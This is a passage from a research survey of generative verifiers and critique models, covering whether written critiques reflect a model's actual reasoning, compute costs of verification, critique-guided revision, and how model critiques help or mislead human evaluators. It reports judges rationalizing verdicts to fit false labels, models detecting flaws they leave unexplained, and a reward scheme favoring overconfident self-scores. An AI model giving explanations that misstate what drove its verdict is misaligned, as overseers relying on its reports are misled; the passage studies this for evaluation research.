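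The verdict also comes after the text, so a push at the blank line may change the verdict by changing the paragraph that follows the line. In the bandage problem, the push towards strictness led the verifier to calculate that −16 + 100 is 84, not 69, and to give the correct result, x + 59. The numbers added in the push contained nothing about bandages, so the verifier had to do the arithmetic itself.

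The direction seems to make the verifier both more careful and more ready to reject. When Zhou and colleagues pushed every check towards strictness, accuracy on correct solutions fell sharply, so the verifier must have written unfounded objections to sound steps. If the direction only controlled whether the verifier recalculates or skims, the push should have done little harm on correct solutions, because recalculating a sound step confirms it. In some of its critiques, then, the verifier is arguing for a conclusion it was already leaning towards.

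To separate the two, a researcher would have to change the text while leaving everything before it alone. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for general reasoning models, requires faithful reasoning to be consistent with the answer and to influence it, and tests for influence by inserting altered reasoning. For the baker's problem, a researcher could replace the verifier's sentence "72 − 40 is 32, so step 2 is wrong" with "72 − 40 is 28, so step 2 is correct" and let the verifier continue. If it still rejected the solution because of step 2, the original sentence probably had little influence on the verdict.

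Retraining gives less direct evidence, because a model that has learned to answer immediately differs from one whose critique has been removed. GenPRM scored 15 points lower on ProcessBench when Zhao and colleagues trained it to give verdicts without writing an analysis, which suggests that writing the analysis improves its verdicts.

Researchers can test more directly how much the explanation matters in models that judge chatbot answers, because they can change the instructions without changing the model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that telling judges to give a verdict with no explanation generally made them less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed as consistent or improved slightly. The explanation seems to matter less for models that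 can do the comparison without it.

What a judge writes first can strongly affect its verdict. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to verify them, but only 1% when it had to write its own answer before comparing the two.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two small judge models decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met a list of criteria. The models wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. The researchers suggest that a mistaken critique can lead a weak judge to a wrong verdict. If so, the critique does influence the verdict, but sometimes makes it worse.

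A stronger model also assessed whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict passed more often than critiques written before it. A critique written afterwards can't have produced the verdict, so a close fit between reasons and verdict is no evidence that the reasons came first. It may even be a sign that the reasons were written to fit the verdict.

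Another way to test a judge's explanations is to change the material it sees. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion for judging medical answers and left the answers unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it reversed in only 16.8% of cases with one model's answers and 32.2% with another's. Something other than the stated criterion must have determined many of the verdicts.

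Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, kept pairs of summaries the same and changed the labels for where each summary came from. They report substantial rationalization, with judges' decisions and explanations shifting to suit false or meaningless labels. The effect was much smaller when the judge first had to write notes citing passages from the source and then score the summaries from those notes alone. The verdict then depends on the written notes, although bias could still affect which passages the judge cites.

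*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) proposes measuring how often swapping such labels changes the verdict and how often the judge's explanation mentions the label. Both measures would work for step verifiers. A researcher could tell the verifier that a professor wrote the baker's solution and see whether it approves step 2 more often and whether any critique mentions the professor.

Looking inside the model doesn't reliably show whether its written reasons are right either, because the computation behind an explanation can be sound and affect the verdict even when the explanation is wrong. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small models to write an explanation followed by a claim, and trained the hidden states behind the explanation to predict the correct label. In an artificial task, swapping in the hidden states from another example's explanation changed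 the claim in 73–89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model without the extra training. Yet in a programming task where those states predicted the label 98.6% of the time, the models wrote fluent explanations of unrelated algorithms.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

General-purpose models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracked which answer a model would give if forced to stop at different points in its reasoning. Many answers never changed, and much of the text came after the last change. The models tested were fairly small. Text that doesn't change an answer may also still confirm it, as when someone checks a sum a second time.

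The written reasoning can also omit what determined the answer. Tapwal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which hints clearly influenced reasoning models' answers, but the models seldom mentioned the hints in their written reasoning.

Neither finding is specific to step verifiers, but general models are also the best verifiers of hard proofs, and their critiques may leave out just as much. A reader should therefore treat a critique as a set of claims to check, not as a record of the model's thinking. A calculation such as "72 − 40 is 32" is just as useful if the model wrote it after reaching a verdict. An approval with no working is much weaker evidence, because the model could write the same words after a thorough unwritten check or no check at all. Asking the verifier to show a fresh calculation for each step gives the reader something to test, but it can't reveal a possible error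 that the model detected and left out.

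## What written checks add to a generator's accuracy

The truth of a critique's reasons matters a great deal to someone who has to act on them. Developers who only want a generator to produce more correct answers can count those answers without checking the reasons. They use generative verifiers to choose among solutions, to give the generator critiques so it can revise its work, and to supply rewards while the generator trains.

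### Choosing among solutions

In most of their tests of ThinkPRM, their verifier trained on a thousand written checks, Khalifa and colleagues combined best-of-N with voting. This method adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose five attempts at the baker's problem give 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and the verifier scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The total is 0.4 for 7 and 1.7 for 8, so the method returns 8 even though more attempts gave 7.

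On 100 competition problems, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM matched or beat a scalar step scorer built on the same model, regardless of the number of solutions. It also led on the 2024 AIME, a harder American contest, this time with plain best-of-N selection.

ThinkPRM also beat its scalar counterpart in beam search, where the verifier decides which partial solutions to continue. The generator proposed four possible next steps for each partial solution, for up to 20 steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM led by about 5 percentage points, and averaging four checks instead of using one added more than 5 further points. The test had only 100 problems, so each gain amounts to about five problems and its exact size is unreliable.

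ThinkPRM was trained only on checks of mathematical solutions, so its results in other subjects are more surprising. On 86 doctoral-level physics questions, it beat the scalar scorer by 8 points when there were 32 solutions to choose from. The scalar scorer's accuracy fell sharply at that number of solutions. On 200 programming problems, ThinkPRM led by 4.5 points. Another scalar scorer, trained on many mathematical step labels, also struggled with code.

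This is probably because a verifier that writes out its check can use what its base model already knows about physics or programming. Heavier training seems to weaken this ability somewhat. When Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000, it improved on mathematics but got somewhat worse on the other subjects.

Averaging four checks per solution clearly beat using one, but averaging eight was hardly better than four. With the same number of tokens, writing several fresh checks worked only slightly better than making ThinkPRM reconsider a single check several times.

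GenPRM was also better than the scalar scorers at choosing solutions on four sets of mathematics problems. Its lead grew when Zhao and colleagues averaged more checks. It worked on solutions by Google's Gemma 3 too, although its training solutions all came from a Qwen model.

Extra checks helped most on hard problems. Going from one check per step to eight raised the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM's ProcessBench score by 2.3 points on grade-school problems and 7.0 points on the olympiad problems from Omni-MATH.

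### The same compute spent on more solutions

These comparisons give every method the same number of solutions and don't count the computation used to check them. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that written checks take more computation than scalar scores and argue that the gains justify it. But the same computation could also have produced more solutions to vote on.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted both costs. If the generator writes S solutions and the verifier writes V checks of each, the total cost, measured in solutions, is:

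C = S(1 + λV)

Here λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Self-consistency needs no checks, so its compute is S. With 32 solutions and 32 checks of each, the verifier writes 1,024 checks. If a check is as long as a solution, self-consistency could use the same total compute to take a vote among 32 × 33 = 1,056 solutions. The fine-tuned verifiers in this study wrote longer checks, with λ set at 2, which raises the total to 2,080.

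The same model solved the problems and checked the solutions. Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned the two smallest models much as GenRM was trained, with GPT-4o writing the training checks, and used the larger models without special training. The middle column shows how much more compute verification needed to match self-consistency's best result, and the last column shows how much more it used to reach the stated improvement.

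| Model and problems | Compute to draw level | Improvement, and compute used |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% with 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% with 512 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned, AIME 2024 | 16 times | almost double with 256 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% with 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% with 16 times |

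When compute is limited, checking is a poor use of it. Generating one solution and 32 checks, each as long as the solution, takes as much compute as generating 33 solutions. The checks may show that the solution is wrong, but there is no other solution to choose.

Self-consistency soon stops improving as the generator makes more attempts. Suppose the generator reaches the right answer in 10% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 30%. More attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote, but a good verifier can still pick out a correct solution.

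For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. Verification therefore matched voting's accuracy at roughly the compute needed to generate 1,000 solutions. The 3.8% improvement in the table came from the largest setting, 256 solutions with 32 checks of each. That setting used as much compute as generating 256 × 65 = 16,640 solutions, or about 130 times as much as the 128 solutions.

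The extra compute is easier to justify on hard problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, verification improved on voting by up to a relative 30%, and on AIME 2024 it nearly doubled the number of problems solved. Better verifiers also need less compute. The fine-tuned Llama verifier reached the same accuracy as the same model without fine-tuning using up to 16 times less.

Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget, C, between solutions and checks as it grows. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew in proportion to C^0.39. With 16 times the compute, the best split therefore has nearly five times as many solutions and about three times as many checks of each.

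Some of the smaller gains are hard to tell from noise. The MATH tests used 128 problems, so a 1.7% gain is about two problems. The verifiers also judged whole solutions rather than steps, and the study didn't include scalar scorers, which take little compute and may be the stronger alternative.

The break-even points are also based on a verifier as large as the generator. Compute per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a verifier one-tenth as large would reduce the compute for 32 solutions, each with 32 equal-length checks, from 1,056 times that of a single solution to about 134 times. The 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM was half the size of the generator it guided in beam search. But its checks may have been several times as long as the solutions, since they are usually 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long.

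Developers can't use voting to choose between candidate proofs, however many they sample, so they need some kind of verifier.

### Sending the critique back

A score can only rank solutions, whereas a critique can also help the generator write a better one. The generator receives the problem, its earlier solution and the critique in one prompt and writes a new solution, which the verifier then checks. This repeats until the verifier finds no errors or the limit on rounds is reached. A useful critique of the baker's solution would point out that 72 − 40 is 32, so the generator could keep step 1 and redo the rest.

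Zhao and colleagues used GenPRM to critique Gemma 3's solutions to problems from AMC 2023, an American school contest. Gemma 3 solved 66.9% of the problems at first, 74.0% after one round of critiques, 76.2% after two and 76.9% after three.

The critiques may not account for the whole gain, because a second attempt may succeed even without advice. About 33% of Gemma's first answers were wrong. If a verifier only flagged those answers and Gemma got a fifth of them right on a second try, its accuracy would also rise by about 7 points. Zhao and colleagues report no test in which Gemma received only a verdict, so it is unclear how much the text of the critiques contributed.

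DeepSeekMath-V2 used revision on a much larger scale. For the hardest contest problems, Shao and colleagues ran this search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of the same statement and 64 critiques of each.
2. The search keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its critiques, preferring critiques that report a problem.
3. For each pair, the model writes a revised proof, which makes 512 new proofs.
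4. The new proofs join the pool, and the search returns to step 2. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

If every revised proof also gets 64 critiques, the same model writes more than 8,000 proofs and about 528,000 critiques in a full search on a single problem.

In 2025, mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs from this search. The model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and got partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90. These results were exceptional at the time, though today's leading models are considerably stronger.

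The model also checked its own proofs well. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the problems it didn't fully solve, it usually found the real flaws. The second finding matters more for anyone relying on the checks, but it comes from only four problems.

Shao and colleagues also tested revision without the large pool. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, they let the model revise a proof up to seven times using its own critiques. The average score improved substantially, but their own verifier assigned the scores. They didn't compare either method with fresh attempts that didn't use the critiques. The contest results therefore show that the whole system worked, but not how much the written critiques contributed.

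### Is it the text or the second chance?

Two studies from 2026 come closer to separating the effect of a critique's content from the effect of a second attempt. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) compares two kinds of feedback from the same supervising model. In Verbal Process Supervision, the supervisor comments on every step and suggests corrections. In Reflexion, it sees only the final answer and writes two or three general sentences.

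In one example, a solution counted the case k = 0 twice in step 5. The step-by-step critique marked steps 1 to 4 as correct and gave the fix, subtracting 1. The generator kept those steps and reached the right answer. When given the general critique instead, which recommended a different way of counting, the generator abandoned a sound method and made a new mistake.

In the main comparison, a high-effort version of GPT-5.4 supervised a low-effort one. The comparison also included a vote among five attempts, which cost slightly less than four rounds of critiques.

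| Problems | Unaided | Vote among five | General critique | Step-by-step critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 92.8% | 89.9% | 86.4% | 94.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| LiveCodeBench V6 (programming) | not reported | 41.7% | 37.9% | 50.0% |

The step-by-step critiques did best in every row, but these are single runs, and Chen reports the best result from up to four rounds. On GPQA, they beat the unaided model by about four questions out of 198.

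The AIME row has a bigger problem because its unaided score is probably wrong, which would make the apparent gain of 63.3 points wrong too. If a model succeeds in 26.7% of its attempts, at least one of five attempts should be right on at most about 79% of the problems. A vote can only return an answer that one of the attempts contains, so it can't be expected to reach 88.9%.

The comparison with Reflexion doesn't isolate the effect of the critique's content either. A supervisor that sees only the final answer has less information for judging whether the solution is wrong, so both its verdicts and its advice may be worse. A cleaner experiment would let the supervisor read the whole solution in both cases and withhold its comments from the generator in one.

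The results were also much less consistent with other pairs of models. Across the 11 settings where Chen reports an unaided score, the best round of step-by-step critiques raised that score in five and lowered it in six. Nemotron-3-Super dropped from 90.2% to 80.0% on AIME with GLM-5.1 as its supervisor. On programming problems, the open models lost between 29 and 64 points. Chen suggests that programming errors often show up only when the code runs. This may partly explain the losses, but a 64-point drop means that revision broke many correct programs.

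Even when critiques from a strong supervisor improve a generator's accuracy, having the supervisor solve the problems itself can work better. With critiques from Gemma 4, a small GPT-OSS model's score on AIME rose from 11.7% to 70.0%, but Gemma 4 scored 89.2% on its own.

*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the text of critiques matters. It used critiques only during training and tested the generator without them. When the generator failed a training problem and the verifier found the error, the generator restarted its solution at the wrong step and at each earlier step. The prompt for each restart contained the preceding steps and the verifier's comments on them. For the restart at the wrong step, the prompt also contained the critique of the error.

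Only a correct final answer earned a reward. The training method compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (attempt's reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If eight attempts at a hard problem all fail, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from them. If one of eight restarts succeeds, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so the generator can learn from the problem.

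By removing parts of the method, Zhang and colleagues could test the restarts with and without the critiques:

| Where training restarts | Critique included | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restarts | No | 74.6% | none |
| Wrong step only | No | 74.8% | 1.2% |
| Wrong step only | Yes | 78.5% | 3.4% |
| Wrong step and all earlier ones | No | 79.1% | 3.8% |
| Wrong step and all earlier ones | Yes | 84.6% | 6.8% |

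During training, letting the generator retry from the wrong step barely improved its accuracy without the critique. Adding the critique raised accuracy by 3.7 points when the generator retried only from that step, and by 5.5 points when it also retried from earlier steps. The earlier retries helped about as much as the critique did, and they require only the position of the error. Some of their benefit may come from more practice, since a failure at step 6 leads to six retries instead of one.

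Accuracy also depended on the quality of the critiques. When Zhang and colleagues used a verifier that had not yet trained alongside the generator, accuracy reached only 75.2%. During normal training, the share of errors that the verifier located correctly rose from 8% to 68%, as judged by GPT-5.

A bad critique can harm the generator by leading it to the right answer through faulty reasoning, which would earn a full reward. Zhang and colleagues' argument that a bad critique can't do harm, since restarts that all fail produce no learning, is therefore too strong.

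TANGO, an earlier method, trains a verifier similar to STRIDE's but turns its comments into numerical rewards for each step. Starting from a Qwen model, STRIDE averaged 51.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.1% for TANGO and 37.0% for training on final answers alone. With a Llama model, the figures were much closer, at 36.0%, 33.5% and 32.3%. Adding step rewards to STRIDE lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.6% to 82.6%. In these experiments, the generator improved more when given the verifier's comments than when trained on step scores based on them.

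### Rewarding the generator

Shao and colleagues used the verifier's scores to reward their proof generator, but also wanted the generator to assess its own work honestly. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws in them.

They therefore had the generator write a proof and then a critique of that proof, ending with a score s′. The verifier gave the proof its own score, s, and graded the generator's critique. The reward was:

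R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta), where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

The scores and terms work as they did in the verifier's own training, except that R_meta now grades the generator's critique. If R_format and R_meta are both 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
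| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

A generator that submits a fatally flawed proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it admits the flaw and 0 if it claims the proof is correct. If it finds the flaw and fixes it, it gets 1. The reward therefore encourages the generator to look for errors before it submits the proof.

The self-assessment part of the reward doesn't encourage the generator to express doubt in proportion to the risk. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the verifier will score a proof 1 and a 40% chance that it will score it 0. If the generator gives its own proof a 1, it earns 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144 on average. A 0.5 earns at most 0.12 and a 0 at most 0.096, so the generator does best by calling the proof perfect. A single perfect score from the generator may therefore mean only that the proof is more likely right than wrong, which is a good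 reason for the search to require 64 perfect scores.

The scheme also measures the generator's honesty against the verifier's judgment. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw, the generator gets the full reward of 1 for rating the flawed proof perfect. The generator began each round of training as a copy of the verifier, so the two may well miss the same errors.

For the same reason, the verifier's ratings are a biased measure of how much the generator improved. On 91 contest-style problems, the verifier rated the generator's proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tested, but only the generator had been trained to score well with this kind of verifier. The contest results, which human experts graded, are much stronger evidence.

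### Why false acceptances cost more

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) studied theoretically how a verifier can make a weak generator strong. The generator proposes a next step and tries again if the verifier rejects it. They prove that a learned verifier can exponentially raise the chance of a fully correct solution, as long as the generator has at least a small chance of producing a correct next step.

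Suppose a generator gets each step of a ten-step solution right 30% of the time. Without a verifier, it completes a correct solution about six times in a million. With a perfect verifier and up to 20 tries at each step, it succeeds more than 99% of the time.

In this example, accepting wrong steps does far more harm than rejecting correct ones. If the verifier rejects half of the correct steps but never accepts a wrong one, a generator with 40 tries per step still finishes about 98% of the time, and all its finished solutions are correct. If the verifier instead accepts every correct step but also 10% of the wrong ones, about 81% of the accepted steps are correct, and only 12% of the finished solutions are free of errors.

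Balcan and colleagues conclude that a verifier in this position should usually be strict, because a false rejection leads to another attempt, while a false acceptance leaves an error that later steps build on. But some leniency can be worthwhile, since in some of their cases allowing the verifier one more false acceptance while it learns prevents an arbitrarily large number of false rejections.

A strict verifier such as R-PRM is much less attractive when people have to read its critiques, because they can't deal with a false objection by trying again. The verifier that improves accuracy most may therefore be tiresome to work with.

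The theory has two limits in practice. It defines a good step as a correct one, so a verifier could keep accepting "6 × 12 = 72" while the solution gets no closer to the number of bags. The verifier also has to learn from an expert who points out the first wrong step in each solution, or from a complete set of correct solutions to each training problem.

Old records of an expert checking a generator may not be enough to train a verifier. If the verifier wrongly rejects a step that the expert would have accepted, the generator may take a different route and make an error that rarely appears in those records. Balcan and colleagues prove that this can greatly increase the rate of false acceptances. Their result supports retraining the verifier on the solutions it actually encounters, as DeepSeek did after each round.

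Shao and colleagues released the model and published the reward formula, search settings and prompts, so outsiders can study in some detail how one leading company used a generative verifier in training in 2025. But the team reports no version of the generator trained with a scalar scorer, or without the reward for self-assessment, so how much the written critiques contributed to the generator's skill remains unknown.

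Google DeepMind's Deep Think also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that language models can verify difficult proofs. They may be right, but a contest score isn't enough to tell whether a verifier's critiques were used as training rewards, to guide revisions or to help choose the final proof.

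## What critiques do for human evaluators

The ProcessBench scores and best-of-N results of ThinkPRM and GenPRM don't measure whether people judge solutions better after reading the critiques. OpenAI tested whether model-written critiques help people evaluate summaries in 2022 and short programs in 2024. Later studies of fact-checking, exam questions and code review have mostly been less encouraging.

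### Finding flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes language models trained to write and criticize summaries that answer questions about a text, such as what a story's setting is. One summary described the setting of a story about a king named Steve as a medieval kingdom. A critique of this summary was that it should have mentioned that the setting is the video game Minecraft.

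They then asked paid labelers to list every flaw they could find in summaries. The labelers worked either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could copy into their own list with a click. The model had written some of the summaries and people had written the rest, including some with a subtle flaw that the writer had put in deliberately.

With the critiques, labelers found about 50% more flaws in only slightly more time. The misleading summaries give the best evidence, because their writers knew which flaw they had hidden. They checked whether labelers had found it and whether the labelers' other objections were valid.

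| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries: hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading summaries: valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Misleading summaries: share of objections that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model's summaries: labeler found at least one flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Model's summaries: average rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The share of objections that were valid hardly changed, but labelers made more objections in total. The figures imply that invalid objections rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary. Even with help, labelers missed the hidden flaw more than half the time.

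The lower ratings in the last row are harder to interpret, because the labelers may have noticed real problems, or the critiques may have made them too severe, given that most of the extra flaws were minor. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one. In addition, the labelers' task was to list flaws, which is only part of deciding whether to accept an answer.

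### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can detect flaws that it doesn't explain. They compared three abilities by the quality of the summaries each one produces:

- **Generating:** The model writes one summary.
- **Detecting:** The model writes two summaries and keeps the one it considers less likely to contain a flaw. Its estimate is the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether there is a flaw, much like the score in GenRM's direct version.
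- **Explaining:** The model writes two summaries and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the summary with the less serious flaw wins.

If selecting summaries by a model's flaw detection gives better results than selecting them by its critiques, the model has information about their quality that its critiques leave out. Suppose a model compares two solutions to the baker's problem and gives the one with 72 − 40 = 28 a 90% chance of containing a flaw. If the model writes only that the solution could show more working, its critique gives a person no good reason to reject that solution, even though the probability alone would have been enough to pick the other one.

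Models were better at detecting flawed summaries than at explaining the flaws, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. The same happened on a logic puzzle, but explaining did better on addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues conclude that models may be able to detect flaws they do not put into words. They also offer a less troubling explanation for part of the gap. A model may recognize the style of a labeler who writes poor summaries and mark the summary as flawed without finding any particular flaw.

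A verifier's score can reflect doubts that the model never writes in its critique. This does no harm in best-of-N selection, which relies on the score, but it matters to people who see only the critique.

### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues studied a harder task, reviewing Python code that ChatGPT had written in response to realistic requests. They needed known errors, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler.

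The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed anything serious, or included invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The raters could give lower ratings to critiques with invented flaws, whereas a reward based only on a verifier's verdict does not discourage such flaws.

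In one example, a user wanted a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT wrote that a file in a similarly named directory could pass this check. A reader can confirm this quickly, because the path "/safedir_old/notes" also starts with "/safedir" but is outside that directory.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. They made fewer comments than the model and sometimes didn't know the libraries involved.

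McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

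The 24% covers only the answers the critic flagged, so the critic was not necessarily four times as good at finding bad answers. If it flagged half of the "flawless" answers, the reviewers marked down 12% of all of them. If it flagged a quarter, they marked down 6%, the same as without critiques. Some reviewers may also have accepted false objections.

### Trading thoroughness against invented problems

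A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues added a search. They forced the model to quote a piece of the code and comment on it, sampled four continuations, and kept the two that the reward model scored highest. They then forced another quote and repeated the process. After four rounds they had 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total:

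total = reward model's score + m × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two quoted passages scores 2.0 and one with five scores 1.4. If m adds 0.1 per passage, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the search picks the shorter critique. If m adds 0.3, the totals are 2.6 and 2.9, and it picks the longer one. A developer can therefore choose a balance without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would help human raters most.

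Contractors also worked with CriticGPT as a team. They started with the model's comments already filled in and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Because people could remove comments they recognized as false or trivial, the teams invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did alone, though still more than people working alone. The teams' reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of people working alone.

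This filtering works only if the reader knows enough to recognize a false comment. The tests on inserted and naturally occurring bugs used only programs with known bugs, so they don't show how often a critique makes people reject correct code.

McAleese and colleagues admit that they did not test whether ratings made with critiques train a better model. They assume that catching more bugs will improve the model, but they also note that a critic can introduce new biases while removing some human ones. If the same critic helps every rater, its biases will appear consistently across the training data.

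Both OpenAI experiments are now history. Their models were far weaker than today's, and people judged summaries and short programs rather than step-by-step reasoning.

### When the model is wrong

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of a model's output help people and which mislead them. Their assistant, built at Google DeepMind, fact-checked sentences written by Gemini. It searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of this output, and one group worked without help.

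The main results cover 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about. Its verdicts on these were right 60.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters. Raters who saw just the search results and quoted evidence reached 73.3%. No other form of help clearly improved overall accuracy.

When the assistant was right, adding its reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy to 86%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the assistant was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unaided raters. Quoted evidence alone did no harm in those cases, with accuracy of 64.0% compared with 61.5% for unaided raters.

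One group of raters saw only the assistant's overall verdict, which makes the study unusually useful for judging what written reasons add. When the verdict was wrong, this group did somewhat worse than unaided raters, but the difference could be chance. For raters who also saw the reasoning, the drop was clear. The study doesn't establish that reasoning made wrong verdicts more persuasive, but there is no sign that raters used it to catch the assistant's mistakes.

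The benefit also faded as raters gained practice. By a later round, raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the full output, with verdicts and confidence levels, made them less accurate.

A critique usually gives evidence, reasoning and a verdict together. A step verifier could instead show readers its calculation, such as 72 − 40 = 32, and withhold its verdict until they have reached their own. This would be worth testing because a calculation is closer to quoted evidence than to an opinion.

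However, telling people what to check may not be enough. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. For every wrong answer, experts had judged at least one of these points likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

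Freelancers who had the list answered 73% of the questions correctly, and those without it answered 74%. They could have done slightly better by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chat assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On the factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the assistant. They may have done well simply by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the assistant's when they didn't. This strategy can work without anyone detecting a mistake, but it stops helping once the assistant knows everything the person knows. The strategy does not explain the improvement on the experiment's reading test.

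People often fail to distinguish a model's good advice from its bad advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

Experts did better in a small study by Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), *EduPanel*. Twelve experienced teachers rated teaching videos, then saw a model's scores and reasons and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the model's scores with false ones. When an accurate score and a false one were paired at random, the teachers agreed more with the accurate one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The instructions told them to verify the model's output, which may have made them more careful than usual.

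The teachers' average error also fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. This improvement is less convincing because a researcher had used the model's comments when deciding the correct ratings. The teachers were also rating the videos for the second time, which may help even without advice.

### Answers, proofs and code

The experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closer to checking worked solutions. People judged Qwen2.5-7B's answers to school-leaving mathematics questions. The model's accuracy was 46.1%, and people who critiqued its answers reached 53.1%. When people also judged the model's critiques, they reached 56.3%, about 9 points above the accuracy of those critiques. People answering alone did worse than the model, so this is evidence that people can usefully check a model that is better than they are at the task. But the critiques added only about 3 points, and the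 model was weak by today's standards.

Judging critiques can also save time. On an English test with a larger Qwen model, people took 22.4 minutes to answer the questions themselves and 15.5 minutes to judge the model's critiques. They generally became more confident too, which is good only if they are also more accurate.

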